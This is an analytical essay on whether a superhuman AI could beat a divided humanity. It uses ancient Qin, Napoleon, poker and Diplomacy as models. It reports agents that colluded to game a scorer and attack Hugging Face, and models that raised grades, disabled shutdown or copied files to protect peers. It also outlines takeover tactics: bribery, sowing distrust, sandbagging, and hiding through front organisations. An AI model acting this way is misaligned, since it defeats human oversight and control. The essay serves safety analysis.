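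Dependence on allies also weakened France. Napoleon raised about 600,000 troops to invade Russia in 1812, but Hui notes that he relied on allies for half of the troops and other resources. He needed defeated states as allies, so he could not destroy their ability to fight. This allowed Prussia and Austria to rebuild their armies and turn on him.

Hui thinks that anyone who wants to rule a whole continent must eventually attack neutral states and his own allies, so his success depends on attacking them in an order that keeps them from combining against him. Napoleon came close to doing this, and a ruler in ancient China succeeded. Hui therefore finds it incomplete to say, as some scholars do, that Napoleon was defeated by overexpansion and not by balancing.

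### How Qin defeated six rivals

From 656 BC, several independent states in what is now China fought, traded and made alliances much as European states later did. Balancing seemed to work there for more than three centuries. Hui describes five states that tried to dominate the others. Each eventually failed, sometimes because a coalition stopped it and sometimes because it overreached.

Qin, a state on the western edge of ancient China, was long one of the weaker great powers. From 356 BC its rulers replaced noble officials with men chosen on merit, introduced conscription, and gave registered men land, which they taxed heavily. Soldiers could earn land and honours for victories, and faced torture or death for desertion. Other states had tried similar reforms, but Qin applied them more thoroughly.

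Qin's foreign policy changed at the same time. Hui counts wars that involved at least one great power and records which state started each. From 656 to 357 BC, Qin started 11 of 161 such wars (7%). From 356 to 221 BC, it started 51 of 95 (54%) and won 47 of those 51.

The six other leading states, Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao, rarely united against Qin, although they had a name for that policy. Only eight alliances formed in response to Qin's 51 wars of expansion, and Qin defeated or broke up five of them. The six attacked each other in 27 of the 95 wars. Hui says this count understates the fighting among them, because it leaves out wars they fought after losing their great-power status.

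Some of the reasons states failed to unite against Qin were mundane. They were tempted to attack neighbours that Qin had weakened, and Qin could often easily take territory from a state that was already fighting someone else. It was also unclear for a long time whom to unite against. Qi was the stronger power until about 288 BC, and four years later an alliance devastated it. Only then was Qin clearly the main threat, and it had already badly weakened several of the other states.

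Qin's rulers worked to keep their rivals from uniting. In 312 BC, when Chu and Qi were allied and each was stronger than Qin, Qin offered Chu's king 600 *li* of territory to abandon Qi. He did, but Qin handed over only 6. The furious king attacked Qin twice, without Qi's help, and lost badly. Later, Qin bribed officials at the court of Zhao to get a capable general dismissed, and then crushed Zhao's army in 260 BC.

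By 257 BC, Qin held about half of the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the six other states could no longer match it even together. Yet in 247 BC an alliance under a single general from Wei drove Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. Qin paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no effective alliance followed. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered the six states one at a time.

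The alliances that did form seem to have helped. Three of the eight defeated Qin. Qin fought 56 wars, including five in which others attacked it, and failed to win six. Alliances therefore probably account for half of its failures, though it faced them in at most a seventh of its wars. The numbers are small, and states may have been more willing to join when Qin looked vulnerable. Still, the six states' main problem appears to have been forming alliances and keeping them together, at least until Qin had grown too strong.

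### What made resistance easier

Hui uses the Chinese case to question how much balancing protected Europe's states. For most of the period after 1495, European kings hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous interest rates and sold public offices to raise cash. Their armies mutinied when the money ran out, and few rulers could absorb the land they won. Such weak attackers were easy to stop, so the survival of Europe's states is weaker evidence that alliances work than it seems.

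Napoleon's France was a stronger attacker, so it is the better comparison with Qin. But other states recognized the danger from France sooner. The French Revolution alarmed every monarchy in Europe, whereas Qin's reforms looked like an improved version of what its neighbours were already doing. For decades Qin could plausibly claim that it only wanted to regain its place among the great powers.

A long contest helps the defenders only if they can recover between defeats and notice what is happening. Austria lost four wars to France and still joined the coalition that defeated it. Qin made recovery much harder for its rivals by killing large numbers of captured soldiers and taking territory in pieces too small to unite the other states against it. When Qin finally moved fast, its adviser Li Si warned that delay would give the remaining states a chance to form another alliance.

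The Channel kept France from invading Britain, so Britain could lose every ally in the coalition and start again with new ones. None of Qin's rivals had a similar refuge. Hui is sceptical of broader claims that mountains and seas saved Europe, since China also had mountain ranges and great rivers between its states.

Britain paid whole governments to fight, which was expensive, while Qin often needed to pay only a few officials. Unified command under one general made the alliance of 247 BC unusually effective, but it also let Qin end the alliance by having him removed.

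Distrust among the defenders could help even a very small invader. Small European forces conquered much larger societies with the help of local allies, as Hernán Cortés did in Mexico with the Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs.

### If the rising power were not human

Every rising power in these cases was a state run by people. Its soldiers grew tired and deserted, its officials took bribes, and its armies generally weakened the farther they marched from home. A superhuman AI might share few of these limits. It could also understand its opponents far better than Napoleon or the kings of Qin understood theirs.

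This objection weakens the encouraging findings most. European coalitions got several chances because France couldn't hold down the states it defeated, and Napoleon was vulnerable because he depended on foreign troops. An AI that needed no human soldiers wouldn't have that problem, and might not leave its opponents able to try again. It might start with other weaknesses, such as having no territory or army of its own, but we can't judge from the historical cases how much those would matter.

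Findings about the defenders apply better to a contest with AI, because the defenders would still be human governments. They would still be tempted to free-ride, to settle scores with each other and to prepare for the wrong enemy. Qin exploited these temptations with bribes, rumours and a false promise. An AI would not need superhuman ability to use the same methods, and could presumably use them at least as well as Qin did.

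Governments have only begun to coordinate on advanced AI. In September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. These arrangements fall far short of an alliance.

The contrast between land and sea powers may also apply to AI, since it concerns how governments judge a threat. An AI that sold useful services and left borders alone would resemble a trading power more than an invading army. If governments judged it as they would a trading power, its growing strength might attract partners instead of opponents. A government afraid of its neighbour might be especially eager to have the AI on its side.

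## Whether the AI is one player and humanity many

Qin was one state, and historians can name the six others that failed to stop it. In poker and Diplomacy, the players are also fixed before the first move. Nobody can list the players in a contest between AI and humanity. In the arguments from poker and from alliances, one AI faces many humans, but there could be several AIs, or humanity could act as one player.

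### What counts as one player

Several people or programs, such as a Dota 2 team, count as a single player if they share a goal and can coordinate their choices. Partners who share a payoff but can't talk freely, like the colluders in adversarial team games, fall between one player and several, and may achieve less than a single player would.

Identical copies of an AI don't necessarily act as one player. When one professional faced five copies of Pluribus, the copies were five separate players, because each bet for its own chips. Two copies of an AI share a goal if each is working to make a particular company prosper, but they are rivals if each is working to get money into its own account. Two unrelated programs could act as one player if they worked toward the same goal.

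The human side could be a single bloc with a common plan, a set of rival states, or the many more firms and factions inside those states, each pursuing its own aims. Counting only states can leave out important players, such as the court officials whom Qin bribed. An AI might need to win over only one company with large data centres, even if that company's government had joined a coalition against the AI.

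AI could be one system, many copies with one goal, or several systems with different goals. It could also be a set of tools that do what their owners want. Like tanks, such tools would make their owners stronger but would not be players themselves.

| AI side | If humanity acts as one bloc | If humanity is divided |
|---|---|---|
| One system | Two sides | One against many |
| Copies with one goal | Two teams | One team against many |
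| Systems with different goals | Many against one, or two teams if the AIs ally | A contest among mixed coalitions |
| Tools that obey their owners | No contest | A contest among humans |

Both arguments assume one AI, or one team of copies, against a divided humanity. The game resembles poker if the humans can't or won't help each other, and Diplomacy if they can. If humanity unites against several AIs, it becomes the outnumbered player, more like the professional among the five copies. Each side might also be a coalition of governments, companies and AIs, in which case the contest might not be between AI and humanity.

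If the AIs are only tools, no AI takes over, but the human group with the best tools might. The history of balancing would then apply fairly directly, since the rising power would be a state or some other group of people.

### Whether several AIs would stay several

The number of AIs could also change during the contest, because the first powerful system might eliminate the others. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, model this as a race between attack and defence. The leading AI needs some time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable an unprepared rival. The second AI starts later and needs some time to prepare a defence. The leader ends up alone if

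attack time < lag + defence time.

If the second AI is 60 days behind and needs three days to prepare a defence, an attack that takes six days to prepare will almost certainly come first. If the lag is only 15 days and the attack takes 30, the same defence should be ready after 18 days, in time to meet the attack. In the model, the time the AIs take to become powerful makes no difference, provided it is the same for both.

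Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker to prepare than defences, and the lag between AI systems to be longer than an attack takes. In their model, either condition alone is enough to leave a single AI. But they assume that the leading AI strikes as soon as it can, and it might not if it expected to gain more from cooperating with its rivals.

### The case that AIs would ally against humans

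AIs with different goals might cooperate because humans hold the resources they all want and might shut any of them down. Even if they couldn't establish trust by reasoning alike or inspecting each other's code, they could negotiate with each other much faster than with people.

Suppose a government offers one AI 10% of a valuable resource for its help against a second AI. The second AI hears of this and counters with 15%. The government could raise its bid, but its ministers need a week to agree on a figure, and by then the two AIs have exchanged thousands of proposals and settled many other disputes. The humans missed most of the bargaining because they were too slow, not because the AIs were loyal to each other.

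Human powers have done something similar. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where no African state was represented, European governments that distrusted each other agreed on rules for claiming territory on the African coast.

But an alliance of AIs would face its own alliance dilemma, since each member could gain by betraying the rest, and humans would need only one informer. Suppose some AIs are plotting to seize a prize worth 100, which they would share equally, and would get nothing if they failed. If two AIs have a 40% chance of success, each can expect 20, so either would do better to accept 25 from humans for exposing the plot. If their chance rises to 80%, each can expect 40, and the offer is too low. But if the plot needs ten AIs, each can expect only 8 at the same odds, and 25 is again the better choice. Adding members may make a plot more likely to succeed, but it also makes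 betrayal more tempting because each share is smaller.

Humans have some advantages in making such offers. They can write contracts that courts will enforce, while AIs plotting to break the law can't take each other to court. A few wealthy people or one government could also fund the reward without the rest of humanity agreeing.

The offer still has to be believable. An AI might doubt that people would honour a large promise once the danger had passed, and an AI that wanted as many resources as possible might not accept a modest one. People would also have to judge whether the accusation was true. If the AIs were much more capable than the investigators, a hostile AI might accuse a loyal one and produce evidence that nobody could check. The reward therefore seems most useful early, while people can still recognize a plot when shown one.

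### The case that AIs would fight each other

If each AI wants to devote all available resources to its own goal, every other AI threatens it as much as humanity does. Developers would keep adding new threats, because even an updated version of the same system might have a slightly different goal.

This rivalry could push an AI to attack before it was ready. Suppose that an AI has a 10% chance of defeating humanity today and will have a 20% chance in a year, and that if it succeeds, every AI that exists at the time is equally likely to end up in control. With two AIs today, its chance of ending up in control is 5%. Waiting a year raises that chance to almost 7% if there will be three AIs by then, but lowers it to 4% if there will be five. With five, the AI does better to attack now, although it will probably fail. Humans would then see several failed attempts and have a chance to respond.

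Rival AIs would also have a reason to stop any AI that came close to winning, just as players in a war game attack the leader. This might protect humanity even if the rivals didn't care about humanity. But the example depends on goals that can't be reconciled. AIs willing to accept part of what they wanted could agree on a division, and they would have less reason to hurry or fight.

Colonial history contains many cases of stronger powers fighting each other instead of uniting against the weaker side. Britain and France fought four wars in North America between 1689 and 1763, with Native American allies on both sides. The Iroquois Confederacy kept much of its independence for decades by dealing with both empires, but its bargaining power depended on their rivalry. After Britain conquered French Canada in 1760, the British commander cut back the gifts of gunpowder and other goods that had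 helped maintain these alliances, and the Native nations could no longer turn to a strong rival of Britain.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans could keep some influence in this way, as small states do within larger coalitions. They therefore consider a world with several superintelligent AIs safer, on balance, than a world with one. They also give a statistical reason. If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome when a single AI prevails, but when many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side.

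The statistical reason works only if the AIs' values vary independently. Developers who use similar methods may make the same mistakes. Nearly all the AIs would then share human values, or nearly none would, and having many would add little safety. Even if a tenth of the AIs were friendly, that might not be enough. Taylor's first theorem shows that in some games a united majority can leave everyone else with almost nothing, so the friendly AIs would be relying on the other nine-tenths to stay divided. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that a long war among AIs could kill people who had no part in it.

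### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. An agent is a language model that works through a long task by itself, for example by running commands on a computer. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that in less than a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

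Each agent had its own task, and many were impossible. The agents that used the message board mostly looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked. They divided the work, and a few acted as coordinators. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work.

The agents' interests hardly conflicted. One agent's success took nothing from another, and a general method of cheating would have helped them all. Each could still have left the risky experiments to others, as countries do when they free-ride on a coalition. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of this. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the rest. One tried to delay such an experiment, but another agent pressed it to keep its commitment, and it apparently went ahead.

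Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by how far the agents put collective efforts before individual goals. The sacrifices are striking, but self-interest could explain most of the participation. Wijk and colleagues had a program classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing more than one reason per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, while 21 gave helping other agents or returning favours as a reason.

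The agents did not always cooperate smoothly. They sometimes ignored requests to wait, and after at least one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. One agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. A handful considered reporting the activity to humans, but Wijk and colleagues found none that did.

About 95% of the agents ran on the same unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident therefore shows that copies of one system can form something close to a team, even when each has a separate task and nobody asked them to cooperate. It is also weak evidence that two models from one developer can work together.

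It reveals much less about systems from different developers, and nothing about systems with incompatible goals. Training might also explain the cooperation. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings, but the investigation did not cover how much this contributed. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

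Cotra, one of the investigators, gives a more alarming interpretation in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). To her, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating AI systems were known for six months earlier to a full takeover. In the scenario she fears, a group of agents keeps running secretly inside an AI company, recruits newer and more capable models, and shapes them to serve the group. The cooperation between two OpenAI models makes this somewhat easier to imagine. But the newer models would have to join the group, and the agents in July never had to persuade a successor with goals of its own.

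### Tests of loyalty among models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models from several developers would protect another AI when doing so conflicted with their instructions. In one task, a model had to grade another AI agent's financial results. The agent had consistently lost money, so an honest report would give it the lowest grade, which would trigger its shutdown. In another task, the model had to clear a server that held the other agent's files.

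All eight models sometimes protected the other agent without being told to, for example by raising its grade, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its files to another machine. They did this more often for agents with a record of good cooperation, in up to 99% of cases, but also for some with a bad record.

Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting two explanations: a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". Only solidarity would give AIs a reason to side with each other against people.

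*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a 2026 replication, tried to distinguish the two explanations. It kept the task and the record of past cooperation the same but replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as they protected the AI. This favours the first explanation, although the samples were small. The main replication used 50 runs per condition. With that many runs, a comparison between rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so a moderate preference for AIs could have gone unnoticed. The replication also never made a model choose between an AI and a person.

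More capable models don't seem to be consistently more protective. In one family of five models, the larger ones generally protected others less. More time to reason made one model more protective and two others less so.

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested favouritism more directly. It adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people receive meaningless group labels and then divide points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. People tend to favour their own group anyway. Wang and colleagues divided 64 AI agents into two groups and had them choose among 13 ways of splitting points.

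The agents also favoured their own group, but this favouritism disappeared when Wang and colleagues told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans. The agents therefore discriminated against other AIs but not against humans, the opposite of what an alliance of AIs against humanity would require. Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm of fairness towards people, and they report that the bias can return when an agent doubts that the other side is human. An AI that wanted allies against a human group might therefore try to raise such doubts.

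Dividing points is very different from dividing power, and these models had little to gain by favouring either side. A closer test could use von Neumann and Morgenstern's matching game, in which any two of three players can profit at the expense of the third. Two models from different developers would play with one human, and each pair could talk privately before every round. If the models had no preference, they would shut out the human in about a third of the rounds in which a pair formed. Researchers could first limit every pair to the same few messages and then remove the limit for the two models. If the models shut out the human more often only after the limit was removed, the cause would probably be faster communication rather than loyalty.

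### The players each argument needs

The argument from poker holds only if the AI side acts as one player and the human side doesn't. The July incident makes it more plausible that copies of one system would act as one player. If the most capable AIs were rivals, each would face opponents as strong as itself, and a program's victory over weaker human players would be little evidence of which AI would win. Some of those rivals might also defend humans, help that the professionals who played Pluribus didn't have.

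The argument from alliances works only if some potential partners would rather join humans than the AI those humans are trying to restrain. If there is only one powerful AI, the potential partners are other humans, and together they must be strong enough to restrain it. The strategy-stealing assumption gives no reason to think they would be, unless they have capable AIs working for them.

Several rival AIs could make a coalition strong enough to stop even a superhuman leader, as in Millidge's original version of the argument. But the AIs might then divide among themselves what the leader would have taken. Humans would get a share only if some of the winning AIs cared about them or needed their help. AIs need human help more while people still run the power stations and chip factories, so the argument weakens as people hand that work over to machines.

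## Other features a game must share with world politics

A game with the right number of players can still be a poor guide to a contest with AI, because six other features affect who wins: whether agreements hold, what players can see, how resources grow, what each outcome is worth, which moves are possible, and whether talk can change what others want. A mismatch between the game and the world on one of these features favours the AI if making the game match the world would improve the AI's chances, and favours the humans if it would reduce them.

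Philosophers of science call this a problem of external validity, or whether a result found in one setting holds in another. Daniel Steel named one difficulty the extrapolator's circle. To know that an experiment is a good guide to some other system, we have to know how that system works, but if we knew that, we would hardly need the experiment. Steel proposes comparing the experiment and the other system only where they are likely to differ in ways that affect the result. For example, we can see that governments, unlike poker players, may talk to each other, even if we don't know how a struggle with an AI would go.

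### Whether agreements hold

A game's rules can forbid agreements, as in poker. They can allow agreements without enforcing them, as in Diplomacy. Or they can provide someone who checks whether players keep their promises and punishes those who don't. World politics is mostly like Diplomacy, with some enforcement, such as inspections under arms treaties.

Players gain a great deal when they can enforce their agreements. In *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory*, Alexander (2010) describes winning a game of Diplomacy by using enforcement from another game. He played Britain and a friend played France. Both also played a medieval role-playing game whose king enforced any oath witnessed by a noble. They swore in that game to remain allies in Diplomacy or forfeit their medieval land and titles. France could then let Britain occupy Brest, which convinced Germany that the two were at war. Few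 allies would risk this trick without such an oath, because the occupier might stay.

Some readers replied that they would call the oath cheating. In world politics, nothing counts as outside the game, so governments can back a promise with trade, loans or anything else they control. This helps whichever side is better at making promises credible. Humans have courts and inspectors, while AIs might be able to read each other's code.

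In Diplomacy, all orders become public at the end of the turn, so a player who promised support and didn't give it can't hide the fact. Politics often lacks this safeguard. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" stands for superintelligence, and here means AI in general) reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury secretary said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement after the talks mentioned this. Even if both governments mean to comply, neither can easily see how the other's officers use their software.

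The rules on agreements in world politics favour the humans more than poker's rules do, because humans are at least allowed to try to unite, but they probably favour the AI more than Diplomacy's do, because a coalition is harder to hold together when its members can cheat unseen. Hidden cheating would also be a problem for an AI's own alliances, though a superhuman AI might be better at detecting it.

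### What players can see

Visibility is whether players can tell how strong the others are and which of them are AIs. In the matches with Pluribus, the professionals knew which player was the program, and everyone started each hand with the same number of chips. A Diplomacy board shows every unit and supply centre, so players can see who is leading, but Cicero's league opponents didn't know it was a program.

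Governments can count each other's warships from satellites, but they can't judge an AI's abilities that way, and even its developers learn about them mainly by testing it. An AI could sandbag by doing badly on those tests on purpose, as a board-game player might hide a lead. The AI could also act through a company or political party whose members didn't know whom they were working for.

Hiding also deprives the humans of an easy way to choose sides. Alexander once moderated a seven-player game in which five players were visiting fellows at the same research institute. They allied against the two outsiders and eliminated both early. He explains this with the example of a lifeboat whose passengers have decided to eat one of the group. Everyone but the victim would gain by agreeing on a name without drawing lots, but each would shout a different one. If one passenger has brown hair and the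 rest are blond, the choice is obvious to all the blonds, even if none of them dislikes brown hair. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point.

An AI that is openly present among humans is in the same position as the brown-haired passenger. "Everyone against the AI" is a simple division that people can agree on without much negotiation. But humans are also divided in many other ways, such as by nationality and religion, and an AI could draw attention to one of those divisions instead. More is hidden in the real world than in either game, which favours the AI.

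### Resources that grow

In world politics, the players don't start out equal, and the total they compete for isn't fixed. The poker players, by contrast, began each hand with equal shares of a fixed total of 60,000 chips. In Diplomacy, the powers start almost equal and compete for a fixed number of supply centres.

The unequal start favours the humans. A hostile AI might begin with only stolen computer time, while people own the factories, the land and the power stations. If the AI's resources grow faster, it could overtake them. Suppose humanity's resources are worth 99 and grow by 3% a year, while the AI's are worth 1 and double every year. After five years, the AI has 32 and the humans have about 115. After seven, it has 128 and they have about 122. These numbers are invented, but any large enough gap in growth rates eventually has the same effect.

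A Diplomacy player can't grow this way without capturing centres from other players, who will resist. The AI in the example takes nothing from anyone, and the humans get richer every year, so they may see no reason to form a coalition until the AI has nearly caught up.

Diplomacy also makes all units equally strong, which is why the winning number is 18. The game's inventor, Allan Calhamer, explains in *Objectives Other Than Winning* (1974) that a leader with 18 units can generally conquer the whole board if the other 16 are disunited. A side with much better weapons could do it with far fewer. A player with better technology can therefore win while still looking small by the usual measures, which favours the AI as long as its technology is improving faster than humanity's.

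### What players win and lose

Games differ in their payoffs, meaning what each outcome is worth to a player, and in how they end. Pluribus and its poker opponents kept a running score, and a player who lost one hand could play the next. Diplomacy ends when one player wins alone or when the survivors agree to a draw, which they share equally however many supply centres each holds.

An essay in VQR argues that war is not a game, because a game's rules define exactly who has won, while people fight wars for purposes outside the fighting. Two governments can both be satisfied with the same peace. A contest with AI might leave everyone better off, if the AI helped to cure diseases and left people in charge, or everyone worse off, if the struggle destroyed the machinery and the people that both sides needed. A zero-sum game can't represent either outcome. The possible gains help the AI, because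 it can offer its opponents a share, and the danger to everyone helps the humans, because it gives them a reason to unite.

The games also differ from the world in whether a loser can recover. A takeover is lasting by definition, so humans would have to prevent it every time, while an AI that could hide copies of itself might need to succeed only once. If each independent attempt had a 10% chance of success, an AI that made seven attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. People would presumably learn something from each failed attempt, as Austria did from its defeats by France, and later attempts might have much less than a 10% chance. This difference favours the AI if it loses little by failing, but it favours humans if the first failure exposes the AI.

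### The player who cannot win

Endings matter most to players who have no hope of winning, because those players may decide who wins. Such kingmaking doesn't require luck, talk or a badly designed game. *Stable Winning Coalitions* (Loeb 1996) gives an example from nim, in which players take turns removing one or more stones from a single pile, and whoever takes the last stone of all wins. Ann, Bob and Carol play in that order, with one stone in the first pile and two in the second.

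- If Ann takes the single stone, Bob takes the other two and wins.
- If she takes both stones from the second pile, Bob takes the remaining stone and wins.
- If she takes one stone from the second pile, two single stones remain. Bob has to take one of them, and Carol takes the other and wins.

Ann can't win, but she can choose the winner. Loeb also considers three-player games generated at random, and in nearly all of them no player can force a win.

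Diplomacy players have argued for decades about what someone in Ann's position should do. Calhamer describes two schools. The "Win Only" school holds that a player who can't win should try to force a draw, and that anything less than a draw is a defeat. The "Strong Second" school gives credit for finishing second, or for surviving until someone else wins. Calhamer sides mostly with the first, since the rulebook recognizes only wins and draws.

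He illustrates why this matters with a postal game in which three players held 17, 11 and 6 centres. The player with 11 could have secured second place by giving the leader one centre, ending the game at 18–10–6. He refused because he cared only about a win or a draw. The player with 6 would have liked to finish second, but attacking the player with 11 would have let the leader win at once. The two weaker players joined forces and held out for a three-way draw. If the second-place player had had different values, he would have ended the game in the leader's favour.

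Walker takes the other side in *Is There Too Much Emphasis on Winning?* (1975). He writes that he would rather play a whole game with one unit than win it, and recalls taking over an Austria with a single army while Russia and Turkey dominated the board. He allied with Russia, persuaded it to betray Turkey, recovered his homeland and finished second with six centres. By his own account, he also contributed a lot to Russia's victory. In *A Diplomacy Game Should Always Result In A Draw*, Hucknall wants players to pursue the best result still open to them, and considers it unfair to the others to set out to help or stop someone else. That rule doesn't settle whether a draw is better than second place.

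A government would face the same choice if an AI that was about to control the world offered it a comfortable place there. Suppose resistance succeeds with probability p, success is worth D to the government, failure is worth nothing, and the AI's offer is worth S. Resisting is better only if p × D is greater than S. For a "Win Only" player, S is zero, so any chance of success is enough. A government that thinks the offer is half as good as a successful defence will resist only if its chance of success is better than 50%. Each government that accepts also lowers p for the rest.

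A leader gives up little by offering another player second place. Calhamer notes that helping someone finish second doesn't conflict with the leader's own effort to win, whereas helping someone to a draw does. Duncan, in *Mitigating Non-Strategic Coalitions* (2016), calls the leader's power to choose the runner-up "princemaking". But second place may not last when the contest has no set end. Calhamer describes the runner-up in Diplomacy as the last or largest power to fall to the conqueror, and remarks that the Mongols gave the worst treatment to those who held out longest.

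Losing players also take revenge. After Turkey betrayed him in another game, Alexander used his remaining strength to help Germany, Turkey's biggest rival, and with Austria's help they pushed Turkey from near the top to a distant third. He hoped to deter future betrayals. Duncan traces the rule behind this to John McCarthy, who proposed around 1950 that a player who can't win should hurt whoever has hurt him most. Duncan points out that it can be hard to work out who that is. If an AI provoked a war between two states, the people of a ruined state might blame the other state instead of the AI, and the AI could encourage the mistake.

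Some designers have tried to prevent kingmaking through the rules. Under the Stop-Next rule, a player must prevent the next player from winning on the next turn if she can. Duncan shows a position in the board game Chromatix in which Pink exploits this rule by arranging the pieces so that Grey's only way to stop Maroon also completes Pink's winning line. A cleverer opponent could just as easily manipulate a coalition that always responds to the nearest threat in the same way.

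Kingmaking therefore favours whoever can best influence the losers. In Diplomacy, the losers have usually spent the whole game fighting each other and have their units in the wrong places for a joint defence. Calhamer says players almost always turn to a grand alliance too late.

### Moves that nobody listed

A game is closed if the rules list every possible move and its effect, and open if players can invent moves. Poker is closed, since a player can only fold, call or raise. Diplomacy's orders are also closed, although the language models that Duffy and colleagues tested gave invalid orders 6–14% of the time. Diplomacy's conversations are open because players may say anything.

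World politics is open throughout, meaning that no part of it has a fixed list of moves. Nobody had listed mass conscription as a move before a government tried it, and OpenAI had not anticipated a software store as a way for its agents to exchange messages. Openness helps the more inventive side, which would presumably be a superhuman AI. A new move may therefore defeat a human advantage that looks secure against known ones.

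Openness also gives the humans options that players in a game don't have. The professionals who played Pluribus couldn't unplug it, change its code or refuse to deal it cards. Governments could take similar steps against an AI that depended on data centres they controlled. They could also ban a dangerous kind of system before anyone built it. These steps become harder once the AI has its own power supply or has made itself indispensable, so this difference between games and world politics favours the humans early in a contest and the AI later.

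### Whether talk changes what people want

Talk can give other players information, change their plans or change what they want. Poker allows almost none of this. In Diplomacy, a message can change a player's plans, but the rules set the player's goal. In world politics, talk can also change what voters, officials and soldiers want.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Tools of Statecraft* (2008) argues that diplomacy conveys reality but doesn't change it. Citing Fred Iklé's *How Nations Negotiate*, it says that a diplomat's first task is to find out whether the two sides' objectives are compatible. If they aren't, a negotiator may walk away or use the talks for "side effects" such as undermining the other side's government. Qin sought such side effects when it bribed officials in Zhao and Wei. So even on this sceptical view, talk can weaken a coalition without converting any government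 to the AI's cause.

Individual people are easier to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released as a preprint in June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or one of several language models. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

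Hackenburg and colleagues tried hard to find strong human opponents. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the best tenth. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions, let them choose the topics and paid them to prepare. They hired professional canvassers at £140 an hour and offered a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

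The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in rating (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

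The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did.

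In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The effects on opinion mostly faded. Five to ten months later, among people who answered a follow-up survey, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When people received a new bonus about four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on what they gave. But the fading didn't undo the original donations. Similarly, an AI that needed a vote, a signature or an unlocked door on one day would only need people to stay persuaded until they had acted.

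These results go further than Cicero's, which showed a program winning at Diplomacy while persuading people less often than humans did, but they are far from showing that an AI could break up an alliance of governments. The participants were paid volunteers in online surveys who talked to strangers by text and had at most £1 at stake. They also heard from only one side, while a minister deciding whether to abandon an ally would hear from the ally too. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, 5.4 points compared with 7.0, and officials usually know their subject. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

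The result for the slowed-down AI suggests that governments could defend themselves easily by insisting on negotiating with an AI at human speed and having staff check its claims between sessions. That would be much harder to arrange for millions of citizens chatting with an AI at home. Overall, the chance to change what people want favours the AI, though by less than the donation figures suggest.

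### Poker with deals and eliminations

A thought experiment shows how several of these features work together. Suppose three rules changed at the six-player poker table with one AI and five professionals, while the cards and betting stayed the same. Players could now talk privately and give each other chips. They would also keep their chips from hand to hand, so anyone who ran out would be eliminated for good and the last survivor would win all 60,000.

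Elimination changes whom players want to attack, as in a three-way duel. In the version Archetti describes, chance decides who shoots next. Suppose the three hit their targets 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, and each aims at the stronger of the other two. The best shot then wins only 29% of the time, compared with 35% for the second-best and 36% for the worst. Poker players can't single out an opponent as precisely as duellists can, but they can raise against one and play less aggressively against another.

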